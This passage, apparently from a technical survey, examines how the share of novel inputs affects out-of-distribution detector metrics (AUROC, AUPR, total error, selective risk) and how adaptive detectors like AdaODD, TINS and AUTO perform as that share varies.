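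*OpenMIBOOD* reports AUPR both ways and combines the two values into one balanced figure, their harmonic mean. This mean also depends on π. For the example detector, it is 94%, 88% and 50% across the columns. AUPR values from different tests are comparable only at the same π, so the graph survey reports them separately for each share it tests. Researchers can also recalculate average precision for a chosen π, as a later section describes.

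### AUROC and AUPR side by side

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) report both measures for eight out-of-distribution detectors. They trained a software agent to land a simulated spacecraft and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine. "Novel" here means affected by a fault, not belonging to a new class. Each detector scored every time step of a landing.

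Each fault began about a third of the way through a recording of up to 500 steps, so roughly two thirds of the steps were novel and random scores would have had an AUPR of about 67%. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each step after the fault began with the same step in a fault-free recording, which set π to 0.5 and the chance level of AUPR to about 50%.

When half the inputs are novel, AUROC and AUPR rank the detectors in nearly the same order. The best detector has an AUROC of 87.4% and an AUPR of 85.1%. The top six come in the same order on both measures, and only the bottom two swap places. One of these two adds up small deviations over time and has an AUROC of 49.5% and an AUPR of 55.6%. The other measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart and has an AUROC of 53.9% and an AUPR of 53.0%. A detector can have an AUPR above chance and an AUROC slightly below it if it gives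 some novel inputs very high scores but ranks the rest badly.

Pairing the time steps also lowered the trajectory-based detector's AUROC from 90.1% to 53.9%. The change in π can't have caused this, because AUROC is unaffected by the number of familiar inputs. The detector's scores rose towards the end of a recording even without a fault, so it had mostly been separating late steps from early ones. The pairing removed that advantage by changing which familiar inputs the test used, and AUROC depends heavily on that choice.

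### Is AUPR better when novel inputs are rare?

Many papers recommend AUPR over AUROC when one group is much smaller than the other. *GOLD* and *What Information Matters?* (2026), both about graphs, warn that AUROC may be "overly optimistic" when novel inputs are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), on classification with groups of unequal size, calls AUPR more informative in such cases and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier.

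Saito and Rehmsmeier are mainly concerned with how people read the results. At π = 0.01, only 12% of the example detector's flags are correct, but a reader may assume that most are because a false-alarm rate of 5% looks low. A plot of precision against detection rate shows the problem directly, whereas the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, looks the same at every π.

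AUROC doesn't rise when novel inputs become rarer, so "optimistic" is still the wrong word for it. Richardson and colleagues trace the idea that it is optimistic to a remark in an earlier paper by Davis and Goadrich, who argued that many extra false alarms may change the false-alarm rate only slightly. That is true when there are many familiar inputs, but a reader who knows π can still calculate the precision at any point on the ROC curve from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

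McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, accept that AUROC can be a poor way to communicate results. They argue that this has little to do with choosing between models. For that purpose, it doesn't matter how high a number is. What matters is which improvements it rewards. They write the two measures in a common form, which in this report's notation is:

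AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) E[F(t) / A(t)]

Here the threshold t is the score of a randomly chosen novel input, E is the average over such inputs, F(t) is the false-alarm rate at that threshold, and A(t) is the fraction of all inputs that the detector flags there. AUROC weights all false-alarm rates equally. AUPR divides each one by A(t), which is small when the threshold is high, so false alarms with the highest scores lower AUPR the most.

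McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping two neighbouring inputs that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPR more near the top. For example, suppose six inputs, ranked from highest score to lowest, are familiar, novel, familiar, novel, familiar, familiar. AUROC is 62.5% and AUPR is 50%. Swapping the first and second inputs raises both to 75%. Swapping the third and fourth instead also raises AUROC to 75%, but raises AUPR only to 58%.

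Whether that preference is useful depends on the consequences of errors rather than on how rare novel inputs are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPR when false alarms have serious consequences and users will act only on the highest-scoring inputs, as when chemists choose a few candidate molecules for costly experiments. They recommend AUROC when misses have serious consequences, because the novel inputs that a system misses are those with low scores. They also recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, as most out-of-distribution benchmarks do.

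They found a further problem with AUPR when the data contain groups with different shares of positives. In one simulation, the share was 5% in one group and 1% in another. Choosing changes by their effect on overall AUPR mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in a more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. On real data, their results were mixed where the two groups had similar shares and clearer where the shares differed more. A detector tuned by AUPR on cameras from several places might similarly favour the places where novel objects are common, though they didn't test that case.

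Saito and Rehmsmeier gave one good argument for preferring AUPR to AUROC. Two classifiers can have the same AUROC but different AUPRs when one is much better among the highest scores. Richardson and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation, then calculated AUROC over only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. This partial AUROC also differed between the two classifiers, and it stayed the same at every π they tried. For a system that can tolerate few false alarms, partial AUROC is a better measure than AUPR unless the test's π matches the π the system meets in use.

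The preference for AUPR has spread with little scrutiny. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommend it over AUROC when the groups differ in size. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

The case for AUPR also depends on the test having a realistic π, because AUPR is supposed to reflect how many flags will be correct in use. In a test with equal mixing, it reflects precision when half of all inputs are novel. The example detector's AUPR in such a test is 94%, the same as its AUROC, even though about seven of every eight flags would be false at π = 0.01.

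## When equal mixing makes the task look harder than it is

A test with a larger share of novel inputs than a detector will meet in use inflates the detector's precision and AUPR. But it usually raises total error and the error rate among the inputs that the system accepts and answers, which makes the task look harder. The claim that equal mixing overstates real-world difficulty is strongest for these two error measures.

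### The lowest total error at each share

Let M(t) be the miss rate and F(t) the false-alarm rate at threshold t. The total error is

total error = πM(t) + (1 − π)F(t)

At any one threshold, the error rate is a straight line in π, running from F at π = 0 to M at π = 1. An operator who knows π can choose the threshold with the lowest error at that share. The lowest achievable error is therefore the minimum of these lines at each π, which always forms a concave curve, like an arch. The curve is zero at both ends because flagging nothing makes no errors when no inputs are novel, and flagging everything makes none when all of them are.

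The slope of the arch at any share is M − F at the best threshold for that share, so the arch peaks where the two error rates are equal. If the score distributions of the two groups are mirror images, swapping the groups doesn't change the arch, so it peaks at π = 0.5 and equal mixing is the hardest mixture by this measure.

Suppose familiar scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and novel scores with mean 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. This detector catches 64% of novel inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which makes it slightly weaker than the example detector. The best threshold is the score at which π times the novel density equals (1 − π) times the familiar density, which is 1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/π).

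| Share of novel inputs, π | Best threshold | Novel inputs caught | Familiar inputs flagged | Lowest total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 0.0997% |

The lowest error in the equal mixture (π = 0.5) is about 17 times the lowest error at π = 0.01. DeVries and Taylor report the equal-mixture value as the "detection error."

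The lowest error does not always peak at equal mixing. If the novel scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, it peaks at 15.9% when π = 0.67, compared with 14.6% at π = 0.5. Equal mixing is still far harder here than a mixture with few novel inputs. An operator can always flag nothing, which gives an error of π, so the lowest error is never higher than π. If a detector's lowest error is 5% in an equal mixture, the test overstates the lowest error in any use where fewer than 5% of inputs are novel.

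### When the threshold stays fixed

The arch applies when an operator adjusts the threshold to the share of novel inputs. Many operators instead set the threshold once, using familiar inputs. The total error then changes linearly with the share of novel inputs, rising if the error rate is higher on novel inputs than on familiar ones and falling if it is lower.

The example detector's total error is 5% plus 25% of π, so it falls from 17.5% in an equal mixture to 5.25% at π = 0.01, as claimed. But in the normal example with the threshold at 1, both error rates are 15.9%, so the total error is 15.9% whatever the share of novel inputs. If the operator lowers the threshold to catch 95% of novel inputs, the detector also flags 36% of familiar ones. Its total error is then 21% in an equal mixture and 36% at π = 0.01, so the equal mixture makes the task look easier.

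At a fixed threshold, equal mixing overstates the difficulty of the task only if the miss rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs usually meets this condition, because most detectors miss more than 5% of novel inputs at that setting. Some easy novel sets are exceptions. In Lee and Kang's tests, Mahalanobis++ missed only 1% of the iNaturalist images on the stronger classifier. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the total error would be 3% in an equal mixture and about 5% at π = 0.01.

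### Low error without a useful detector

Despite its low error of 0.95%, the detector is only slightly better than no detector. Of 10,000 inputs at π = 0.01, 100 are novel. At the best threshold, the detector catches about 10 of them, misses 90 and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of 95 errors, compared with 100 without a detector.

In the equal mixture, flagging nothing (or everything) produces 5,000 errors and using the detector produces about 1,590, a reduction of 68%. The reduction is 30% at π = 0.1 and only 5% at π = 0.01. Compared with having no detector, the task gets harder as novel inputs become rarer, even though the total error falls. The detector's scores and its AUROC of 92% are the same at every share.

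Estimating how many inputs a system will mishandle requires the total error at the share of novel inputs the system meets in use. An equal mixture of novel and familiar inputs usually overstates that error. It also greatly overstates the reduction in errors from adding a detector, which is the figure needed to decide whether to install one.

### What misses and false alarms cost

Total error counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is why the best threshold at π = 0.01 lets nine out of ten novel inputs through. Few operators would accept that many misses, since a car that fails to flag a horse may hit it, while a false alarm may only hand control back to the driver unnecessarily.

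Suppose a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm. The expected cost per input is πkM + (1 − π)F, measured in false alarms. This has the same form as the total error, with the share π replaced by

effective share = πk / (πk + 1 − π)

A cost ratio therefore has the same effect as a change in the mixture. At π = 0.01, a ratio of 99 gives an effective share of 0.5, so the best threshold is the same as in an equal mixture with equal costs. The table below applies four cost ratios to the normal example at π = 0.01. The last column compares the detector's cost with that of flagging nothing or flagging everything, whichever is lower.

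| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Effective share | Novel inputs caught | Familiar inputs flagged | Total error | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.7% | 0.05% | 0.95% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 44% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 28% |
| 99 | 50% | 84% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 98% | 56% | 56% | 28% |

With a ratio of 99, an equal mixture doesn't overstate the total error, because the operator will choose a threshold that also gives 15.9% errors in use. With a ratio of 1,000, the operator will accept a total error of 56%, far above the lowest error in the equal mixture. So when the operator sets the threshold by cost, equal mixing exaggerates the error only if misses aren't expensive enough to make up for the rarity of novel inputs.

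Equal mixing is also a reasonable test for a system in which novel inputs are rare but missing one is proportionately serious. This is a better justification than convenience, but researchers seldom give it, and it would require estimating both the share of novel inputs and how serious each kind of error is.

### Errors among accepted inputs

In many systems, the detector screens inputs for a classifier, which answers every input that the detector doesn't flag. Users see only these answers, so the error rate of the answers may matter more to them than the detector's own errors. Researchers call this error rate the *selective risk* and the fraction of inputs answered the *coverage*.

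Every accepted novel input produces a wrong answer, because its true class isn't on the classifier's list. These inputs make up π(1 − D) of the total, where D is the detection rate. Accepted familiar inputs make up (1 − π)(1 − F). The classifier gets some of these wrong too. If e is the fraction of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and misclassifies, then

selective risk = [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)e] / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

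The denominator is the coverage. For the example detector, with D at 70%, F at 5% and e assumed to be 4%, 10,000 inputs give these results:

| Share of novel inputs, π | Accepted inputs | Novel inputs accepted | Familiar inputs accepted and misclassified | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,250 | 1,500 | 200 | 27.2% |
| 10% | 8,850 | 300 | 360 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 9,435 | 30 | 396 | 4.5% |
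| 0.1% | 9,494 | 3 | 400 | 4.2% |

The claim holds more generally for selective risk than for total error. Selective risk is a weighted average of the error rate on accepted novel inputs, which is 100%, and the error rate on accepted familiar inputs, which is 4.2% in this example. Lowering π shifts weight from the first to the second, so the risk falls at any fixed threshold that lets some novel inputs through. This is true whether or not misses are more frequent than false alarms, as long as the classifier gets at least some of the accepted familiar inputs right.

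An equal mixture can also mislead developers about which change would improve the system most. A detector that caught every novel input, with the same false alarms, would lower the selective risk to 4.2% at every share, a drop of 23 percentage points in the equal mixture but 0.3 points at π = 0.01. Halving the classifier's own mistakes, from 4% of familiar inputs to 2%, would lower the risk by 1.6 points in the equal mixture and by 2.1 points at π = 0.01. Where novel inputs are rare, a developer who cares about selective risk should probably work on the classifier first.

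However, a system can have a low selective risk and still reject many familiar inputs, because false alarms don't count as errors in this measure. It can lower its selective risk by answering only the few inputs it is surest about. At π = 0.01, the example detector rejects 565 of 10,000 inputs, and 495 of those are familiar. Selective risk is therefore informative only alongside coverage.

### Choosing a score when the share is explicit

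Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, made the share of familiar inputs an explicit parameter of selective risk. They call it α, so π is 1 − α. A second parameter, β, gives a weight of β to each misclassified familiar input and 1 − β to each accepted novel input. They point out that practitioners can choose β freely but have no control over α and probably know little about it.

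They varied the two parameters separately for an image classifier with 200 ImageNet classes. The simple score that uses the largest class probability did best when misclassified familiar images accounted for most of the risk, either because novel images were rare or because accepting one carried a small penalty. As novel images contributed more to the risk, other scores improved relative to this simple score, and some overtook it.

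The reason is that a score can be good at finding one kind of error and bad at finding the other. Xia and Bouganis report how many errors of each kind get through when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar images that the classifier gets right. The classifier misclassifies 19% of familiar images. These figures determine the selective risk at any share of novel inputs. The table gives that risk for three scores, counting both kinds of error equally and averaging the rates over nine novel sets. *Energy* combines all the network's raw outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. *SIRC*, which Xia and Bouganis developed, combines a score based on the class probabilities with one based on the network's internal representation of the image. For the first, the version here uses entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

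| Score | Misclassified familiar images accepted | Novel images accepted | Risk at π = 50% | Risk at π = 10% | Risk at π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 52% | 43% | 40.9% | 16.1% | 11.9% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% | 38.7% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| SIRC | 54% | 30% | 34.4% | 15.0% | 12.1% |

All three risks fall as novel images become rarer, as claimed, but the ranking of the scores also changes. Energy beats the simple score in the equal mixture but is clearly worse at π = 0.1. SIRC is the best of the three until π falls to about 0.03, below which the simple score is slightly better. A developer who chose between Energy and the simple score on an equal mixture could therefore pick the wrong one for a system that receives few novel images.

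Which score does better also depends on the kind of novel image. Xia and Bouganis found that Energy did worse than the simple score at every share they tried when the novel sets resembled the familiar classes. The crossover in the table comes from an average that includes very different images, such as random noise and tissue samples.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for this kind of system. In the notation used here, the system should reject an input x when

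(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p_max(x)) + c_out × p_ood(x)/p_id(x) > c_in

Here p_max(x) is the true probability of the most likely class, so the first term measures the risk of misclassifying x if it is familiar. The ratio in the second term comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The constant c_in is the penalty for rejecting a familiar input, and c_out is the penalty for accepting a novel one.

These constants depend on the share π. If each kind of mistake has a fixed penalty, c_out is proportional to π, while c_in and the weight on misclassification are proportional to 1 − π. Dividing through by 1 − π leaves the ratio multiplied by π/(1 − π), which is 1 in an equal mixture and 1/99 at π = 0.01. An input that is ten times as probable among novel inputs as among familiar ones therefore adds 10 to the left-hand side in the first case and about 0.1 in the second, before factoring in the penalties.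 As novel inputs become rarer, the rule relies increasingly on the classifier's confidence alone, which is the pattern Xia and Bouganis observed.

Narasimhan and colleagues also consider an operator who limits the total fraction of inputs that the system may reject, for instance because people have to review the rejected ones. With a limit of 10%, a system can reject at most a fifth of the novel inputs in an equal mixture, however good its scores are. At π = 0.01, it could reject all the novel inputs and still have room to reject doubtful familiar ones. An equal mixture makes this task much harder because the novel inputs don't fit within the limit.

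### Measured results at different shares

The *area under the risk-coverage curve* summarises selective risk over all thresholds. To calculate it, researchers rank the inputs by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, let the system answer more and more of them, and average the error rate over all levels of coverage. Lower values are better.

Narasimhan and colleagues measured this area with 25%, 50% and 75% novel images, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows their results with house numbers from SVHN as the novel images. The penalty is 0.75 for accepting a novel image and 0.25 for misclassifying a familiar one, except in the last two rows, which use different penalties and an equal mixture. The "reject class" method trains the classifier with an extra class for unfamiliar images, using an unlabelled collection that contains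 some. The last column shows one of the methods that Narasimhan and colleagues built from their optimal rule.

| Share of novel images | Cost of accepting a novel image | Largest class probability | Reject class | Method based on the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.127 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.318 | 0.287 | 0.223 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.501 | 0.460 | 0.395 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.261 | 0.296 | 0.237 |
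| 50% | 0.90 | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.207 |

The simple score's area is nearly twice as large in the equal mixture as at 25%, and the area rises with the share of novel images for all three methods. With scenery photographs from Places365 as the novel images, the simple score's area rises in almost the same way, from 0.186 to 0.337 to 0.518.

The comparison between methods is less stable. The reject-class method beats the simple score at 50% and 75% but trails it by 0.004 at 25%. That gap doesn't show that the reject-class method is worse, because the 95% confidence intervals for these two methods in the equal mixture are about ±0.02. Changing the cost of accepting a novel image has a similar effect to changing the share. The reject-class method loses to the simple score at a cost of 0.50 and clearly beats it at 0.90. The method based on the optimal rule beats both in every row.

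The lowest share of novel inputs in these experiments is 25%, which is still high for many uses. They support the direction of the claim but don't measure how large the effect is when novel inputs are rare.

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) report a more extreme contrast in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that a system should reject both misclassified and novel inputs, so they count both as errors. For a classifier trained on 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the area for the simple score rose from 0.075 on familiar images alone to 0.773 when they added novel ones. Their benchmark has 4,000 familiar test images and 29,640 novel ones, so π is 0.88 if the test pools them all.

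Here too, the better method depends on the mixture. Outlier Exposure, the training method of Hendrycks and colleagues, had a worse area (0.094) than the simple score on familiar images alone, but a better one (0.740) when novel images were included. It made the classifier slightly less accurate on familiar images but better at detecting several kinds of novel image.

### How much of the area comes from the mixture

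A value of 0.773 looks terrible on a scale from 0 to 1, but no detector could have come close to zero in that test. Once a system has answered every familiar input that it can get right, any further answers must be wrong. If r is the error rate when the system answers everything, a perfect ranking still gives an area of

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

When all the images in Kim and colleagues' benchmark are pooled, r is 0.91 for the simple score's classifier. A perfect ranking would give the minimum area, 0.70, and a random ranking would give about 0.91. The measured area of 0.773 is closer to perfect than to random, and most of the gap between 0.075 and 0.773 comes from the number of novel images rather than from ranking errors.

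Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend this area as the main measure for any method meant to catch a classifier's mistakes. They count novel inputs as failures, but for tests with new classes they remove the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so that the result reflects only how well a method handles novelty. Removing these inputs makes the measure even more sensitive to the share of novel inputs. Without its misclassified familiar inputs, the example system has a selective risk of 25% in an equal mixture and 0.33% at π = 0.01, a fall by a factor of 75 rather than 6.

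In their results, the simple score had an area of 0.429 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN images as the novel ones. With the two datasets' roles reversed, the area was 0.055. The standard SVHN test set has 26,032 images and the CIFAR-10 one has 10,000. If the tests used all of them, the share of novel images after removing the misclassified familiar images was about 0.73 in the first test and 0.29 in the second. A perfect ranking would then have given areas of about 0.38 and 0.05, so most of the difference comes from the sizes of the test sets, not from novelty being far easier to detect in the second test.

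The same problem affects comparisons between novel sets. With the CIFAR-10 classifier, the area was 0.226 for CIFAR-100 images, about half the figure for SVHN. But CIFAR-100 has only 10,000 test images, so its minimum is only about 0.16. The simple score was 0.06 above the minimum for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 above it for SVHN, so CIFAR-100 was, if anything, harder to rank, despite its smaller area.

Jaeger and colleagues describe a variant of the measure that subtracts this minimum, but they prefer the plain area because subtraction removes the classifier's accuracy from the result. That is a good reason to use the plain area when comparing classifiers on one test. Across tests with different shares of novel inputs, the plain area mostly reflects the mixture, and the area above the minimum also depends on π.

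## Detectors that learn from the mixture they are tested on

Unlike the detectors discussed so far, an adaptive detector uses the unlabelled inputs it receives to adjust its scores or its threshold, so the share of novel inputs, π, can change even its AUROC and FPR95. In most experiments that vary π, these detectors miss more novel inputs when such inputs are rare, so a test with equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs overstates how well they would detect rare ones.

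In this section, FPR95 is the miss rate when 95% of familiar inputs pass.

### Learning during the test

AdaODD, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) present in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, is one of the simpler adaptive detectors. It keeps a memory of examples and never retrains the network. At the start, the memory holds only training images, each with a weight of 1. The detector then handles each new input in four steps:

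1. The network converts the input into a list of numbers, z, its internal representation.
2. The detector finds the k stored examples closest to z.
3. It multiplies each distance by the stored example's weight and averages the results. If this score is above the threshold λ, it flags the input.
4. If the score is above γλ, where γ is a safety margin of at least 1, the detector stores the input as a novel example with a weight of 5 or 10. If the score is below λ/γ, it stores the input as a familiar example with a weight of 1.

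Without the extra weight, a new horse would look familiar because it is close to a stored horse.

Suppose λ is 0.5, γ is 1.5, k is 3 and novel examples have a weight of 5. The first horse is at distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 from its nearest training images. Its score is their mean, 0.8, which is above λγ = 0.75, so the detector flags and stores it. A second horse looks more like the training data, with distances of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. These alone would give it a score of 0.45, and the detector would miss it. But the stored horse is also at a distance of 0.4 and replaces the furthest of the three neighbours. This raises the score to (5 × 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.95, so the detector flags the second horse too.

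AUTO, described below, retrains part of the network during the test. Several recent methods use CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to compare each image with the names of the familiar classes and with unrelated "negative" words. *AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) adds stand-ins for novel classes based on images seen during testing. *ANTS* stores images that are probably novel and describes them using a model that handles both images and text.

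### Mistakes in the memory

The same arithmetic causes errors if the first "horse" was really a bus with unusual paintwork. A later bus at the same distances as the second horse would also score 0.95, so the detector would wrongly flag it and store it as another novel example, making further mistakes on nearby inputs more likely.

The share of stored examples that are actually novel depends on π exactly as precision does. If the example detector stored everything it flagged, 93% of its stored examples would be novel in an equal mixture, but only 12% at π = 0.01.

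A stricter rule for storing examples helps, but at a price. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*, learn only from inputs whose scores are more than three standard deviations from the familiar average. In the normal example of the previous section, where novel scores average two standard deviations above familiar ones, this rule would give the following results for 10,000 inputs:

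| Share of novel inputs, π | Genuine novel examples | Familiar inputs mistaken for novel | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 793 | 7 | 99% |
| 1% | 16 | 13 | 54% |

At π = 0.01, nearly half the examples are wrong, and the detector has only 16 real ones to learn from. The calculation also leaves out the feedback from earlier mistakes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that AdaODD missed more novel images on ImageNet as its safety margin grew. It missed 16% with no margin (γ = 1), 30% with γ = 1.1 and 38% with γ = 1.2. When it stored no novel examples, it missed 54%.

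They also tried a related score that compares the distances to stored novel and familiar examples more directly. When they supplied a tenth of the test set as correctly labelled novel examples, the average FPR95 was 0.9% and AUROC was 99.8%. When the detector had to label the examples itself, FPR95 was 99.8% and AUROC was 1.8%, so it ranked nearly every novel image as more familiar than the familiar ones. They attribute this to the memory of novel examples, which starts empty and later takes in some wrong examples. Both problems should be worse when novel inputs are rare, although this experiment didn't vary π.

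### The TINS experiment

The widest range of π comes from Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*. TINS builds on InterNeg, a CLIP-based detector that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*. Both calculate a familiarity score of roughly this form:

familiarity = F / (F + N)

F is the sum of the image's match scores with the familiar class names, and N is the sum of its match scores with the negative words. When an image's familiarity falls below a fixed cut-off, the detector converts the image into an artificial piece of text and, if the text passes a filter, adds it to the negative words. Later images that resemble this one get a larger N and a lower familiarity.

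Storing a familiar image lowers the scores of other familiar images like it. The threshold must then be looser for 95% of familiar images to pass, so more novel images pass too. FPR95 rises even though the novel images are the same.

TINS has several safeguards against this. It pushes each new text away from the average image of every familiar class, and it averages scores over groups of negative words so that a longer list doesn't lower every image's familiarity. With these safeguards, the detector missed 7% of novel images on average over four novel sets, compared with 44% without them and 25% for NegLabel, a CLIP-based detector that doesn't adapt.

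Yang, Feng and colleagues varied π by changing the number of familiar images while keeping 10,000 scenery photographs from the SUN dataset as the novel ones.

| Familiar to novel | Familiar images | π | Novel images that TINS missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:50 | 200 | 0.98 | 2.25% |
| 1:10 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 2.18% |
| 1:5 | 2,000 | 0.83 | 2.13% |
| 1:1 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 2.47% |
| 5:1 | 50,000 | 0.17 | 2.65% |
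| 10:1 | 100,000 | 0.09 | 3.48% |
| 50:1 | 500,000 | 0.02 | 12.22% |

The miss rate hardly changes until novel images become a small minority. When their share, π, is 0.02, the miss rate is about five times that in the equal mixture. InterNeg's miss rate was 3.80% at a familiar-to-novel ratio of 1:50 and 15.66% at 50:1. If 1% of familiar images fell below the cut-off for storing, the detector would have 100 mistaken candidates at 1:1 and 5,000 at 50:1, compared with at most 10,000 candidates that are actually novel.

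Adaptation still seems worthwhile at π = 0.02. NegLabel missed 20.5% of the SUN images in the standard test, and Yang, Feng and colleagues report that TINS did better than NegLabel at every ratio. But the advantage at this ratio is much smaller than in the equal mixture.

The familiar images in this experiment came from the ImageNet training set. The standard test uses the 50,000 validation images, which are too few for the last two rows. With 10,000 SUN images, the standard test has a ratio of 5:1. At that ratio, TINS missed 3.84% in the standard test and 2.65% in the experiment, so the training images seem to make the task easier. TINS calculates its class averages from 16 training images per class, but these are little more than 1% of the training set, so overlap with them probably explains little of the gap. Every row uses training images, so they can't explain why the miss rate rises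 down the table, but they probably make the miss rates too low.

Stream length is a more serious confound. The 50:1 test has 510,000 images and the 1:1 test has 20,000, so the detector had far more opportunities to store mistakes in the 50:1 test. Every test also included 10,000 novel images, whereas in a stream of fixed length the detector would have fewer to learn from as π fell. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of π. The lowest π tested was 2%, which may still be well above the share in many uses.

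### An earlier experiment with AUTO

Three years earlier, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *AUTO* with a very different method. AUTO processes one image at a time. When the classifier is very confident, AUTO replaces the stored familiar example of the predicted class with the image. When confidence is very low, AUTO trains the last block of the network to be less certain about the image, while also training on the stored examples so that the network doesn't forget its classes.

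The table shows FPR95 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The last row needs no π because the network doesn't change.

| Share of novel images, π | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23.5% | 42.1% |
| 70% | 16.5% | 46.3% |
| 50% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 52.9% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 77.8% |
| No adaptation | 78.6% | 81.5% |

On Places365, AUTO's adaptation lowers the miss rate by 34 percentage points in the equal mixture but by less than 4 points at π = 0.1, a share at which TINS has barely changed. On Textures, the miss rate rises again when the share is very high (π = 0.9). Yang, Liang and colleagues suggest that novel images can then get into the store of familiar examples.

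Another result in the same paper conflicts with this one. Averaged over six novel sets, AUTO's FPR95 is 13.3% at π = 0.5 and 13.1% at π = 0.1. But the miss rates for Textures and Places365 in the 10% row would put the six-set average at 20% or more, even if AUTO missed nothing in the other four sets. The six-set comparison uses the largest class probability as its score, but the choice of score makes little difference to AUTO's average in the equal mixture. AUTO's table is therefore weaker evidence for the pattern than it appears.

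### The order of the stream

An adaptive detector's results also depend on when the novel inputs arrive. Yang, Feng and colleagues tested the same images in three orders, so π was the same in each. The figures are miss rates averaged over four novel sets.

| Order | InterNeg | TINS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.0% | 6.7% |
| All familiar images first | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| All novel images first | 9.1% | 5.6% |

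InterNeg misses less than a third as many novel images when all the familiar ones come first. This is probably because it scores every familiar image before it has stored any real novel example, so only familiar images wrongly stored as novel can lower the familiar scores. Both blocked orders make the detectors look better than a random order does, but few real systems receive inputs in blocks.

AdaODD's main results come from an even more unusual stream, which contains only novel images (π = 1). Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the threshold on familiar images beforehand. They recognised that a detector could exploit this setup by flagging everything, so they ran the familiar images through the adapted detector afterwards. On ImageNet, 93.1% passed, down from 95%. The reported miss rate of 16% therefore goes with a false-alarm rate of about 7%, so it isn't strictly an FPR95, which requires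 5%.

They also shuffled familiar and novel images together, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, and the results barely changed. The miss rate went from 2.2% to 2.3% for house numbers and from 15.8% to 15.0% for textures. The order of the images therefore seems to matter little, but the test provides little evidence about performance when novel images are rare. If they used the whole datasets, novel images made up at least a third of each stream.

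In AUTO's main CIFAR tests, half the inputs are novel (π = 0.5). Yang, Liang and colleagues also tested AUTO on two novel sets one after the other, and on two mixed together. It missed 42% of the novel images in a mixture of house numbers and scenery, compared with about 1% of the house numbers and 52% of the scenery when each was tested separately.

Novel inputs that come earlier in the stream can improve or worsen an adaptive detector's results on later ones. AdaODD missed 15.8% of textures when they were the only novel set, but 3.8% after it had processed three other novel sets. For TINS, the share missed rose from 10.1% to 22.8% after three other sets. An adaptive detector's result therefore depends on the whole history of the stream as well as on π.

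### Novel inputs in the training data

Some detectors learn from unlabelled data before the test instead of during it. A developer might label a few thousand images and add a much larger unlabelled collection, which is likely to contain some novel classes. The share of novel images in that collection is separate from π. The detector is fixed once training ends, so π does not affect its AUROC.

Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2024), in *ProSub*, varied the share of novel images in the unlabelled training data. Their method estimates the probability that each unlabelled image is familiar. It trains the classifier on the images that are probably familiar, and trains the network to separate familiar images from novel ones. As the share of novel images rose, AUROC rose because the network had more of them to learn from, but accuracy on the familiar classes fell because there were fewer familiar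 images to train on. A share of about 40% to 50% gave the best compromise between the two.

That result may depend on the test using the same novel classes as the unlabelled data. In a separate experiment, ProSub's AUROC was 0.80 for novel classes that had appeared in the unlabelled data and 0.71 for classes that hadn't. Yang, Liang and colleagues found a larger gap for WOODS, another method that trains on unlabelled data collected in advance. WOODS missed 24% of the novel images from one dataset, but 76% when they were replaced with scenery from Places365.

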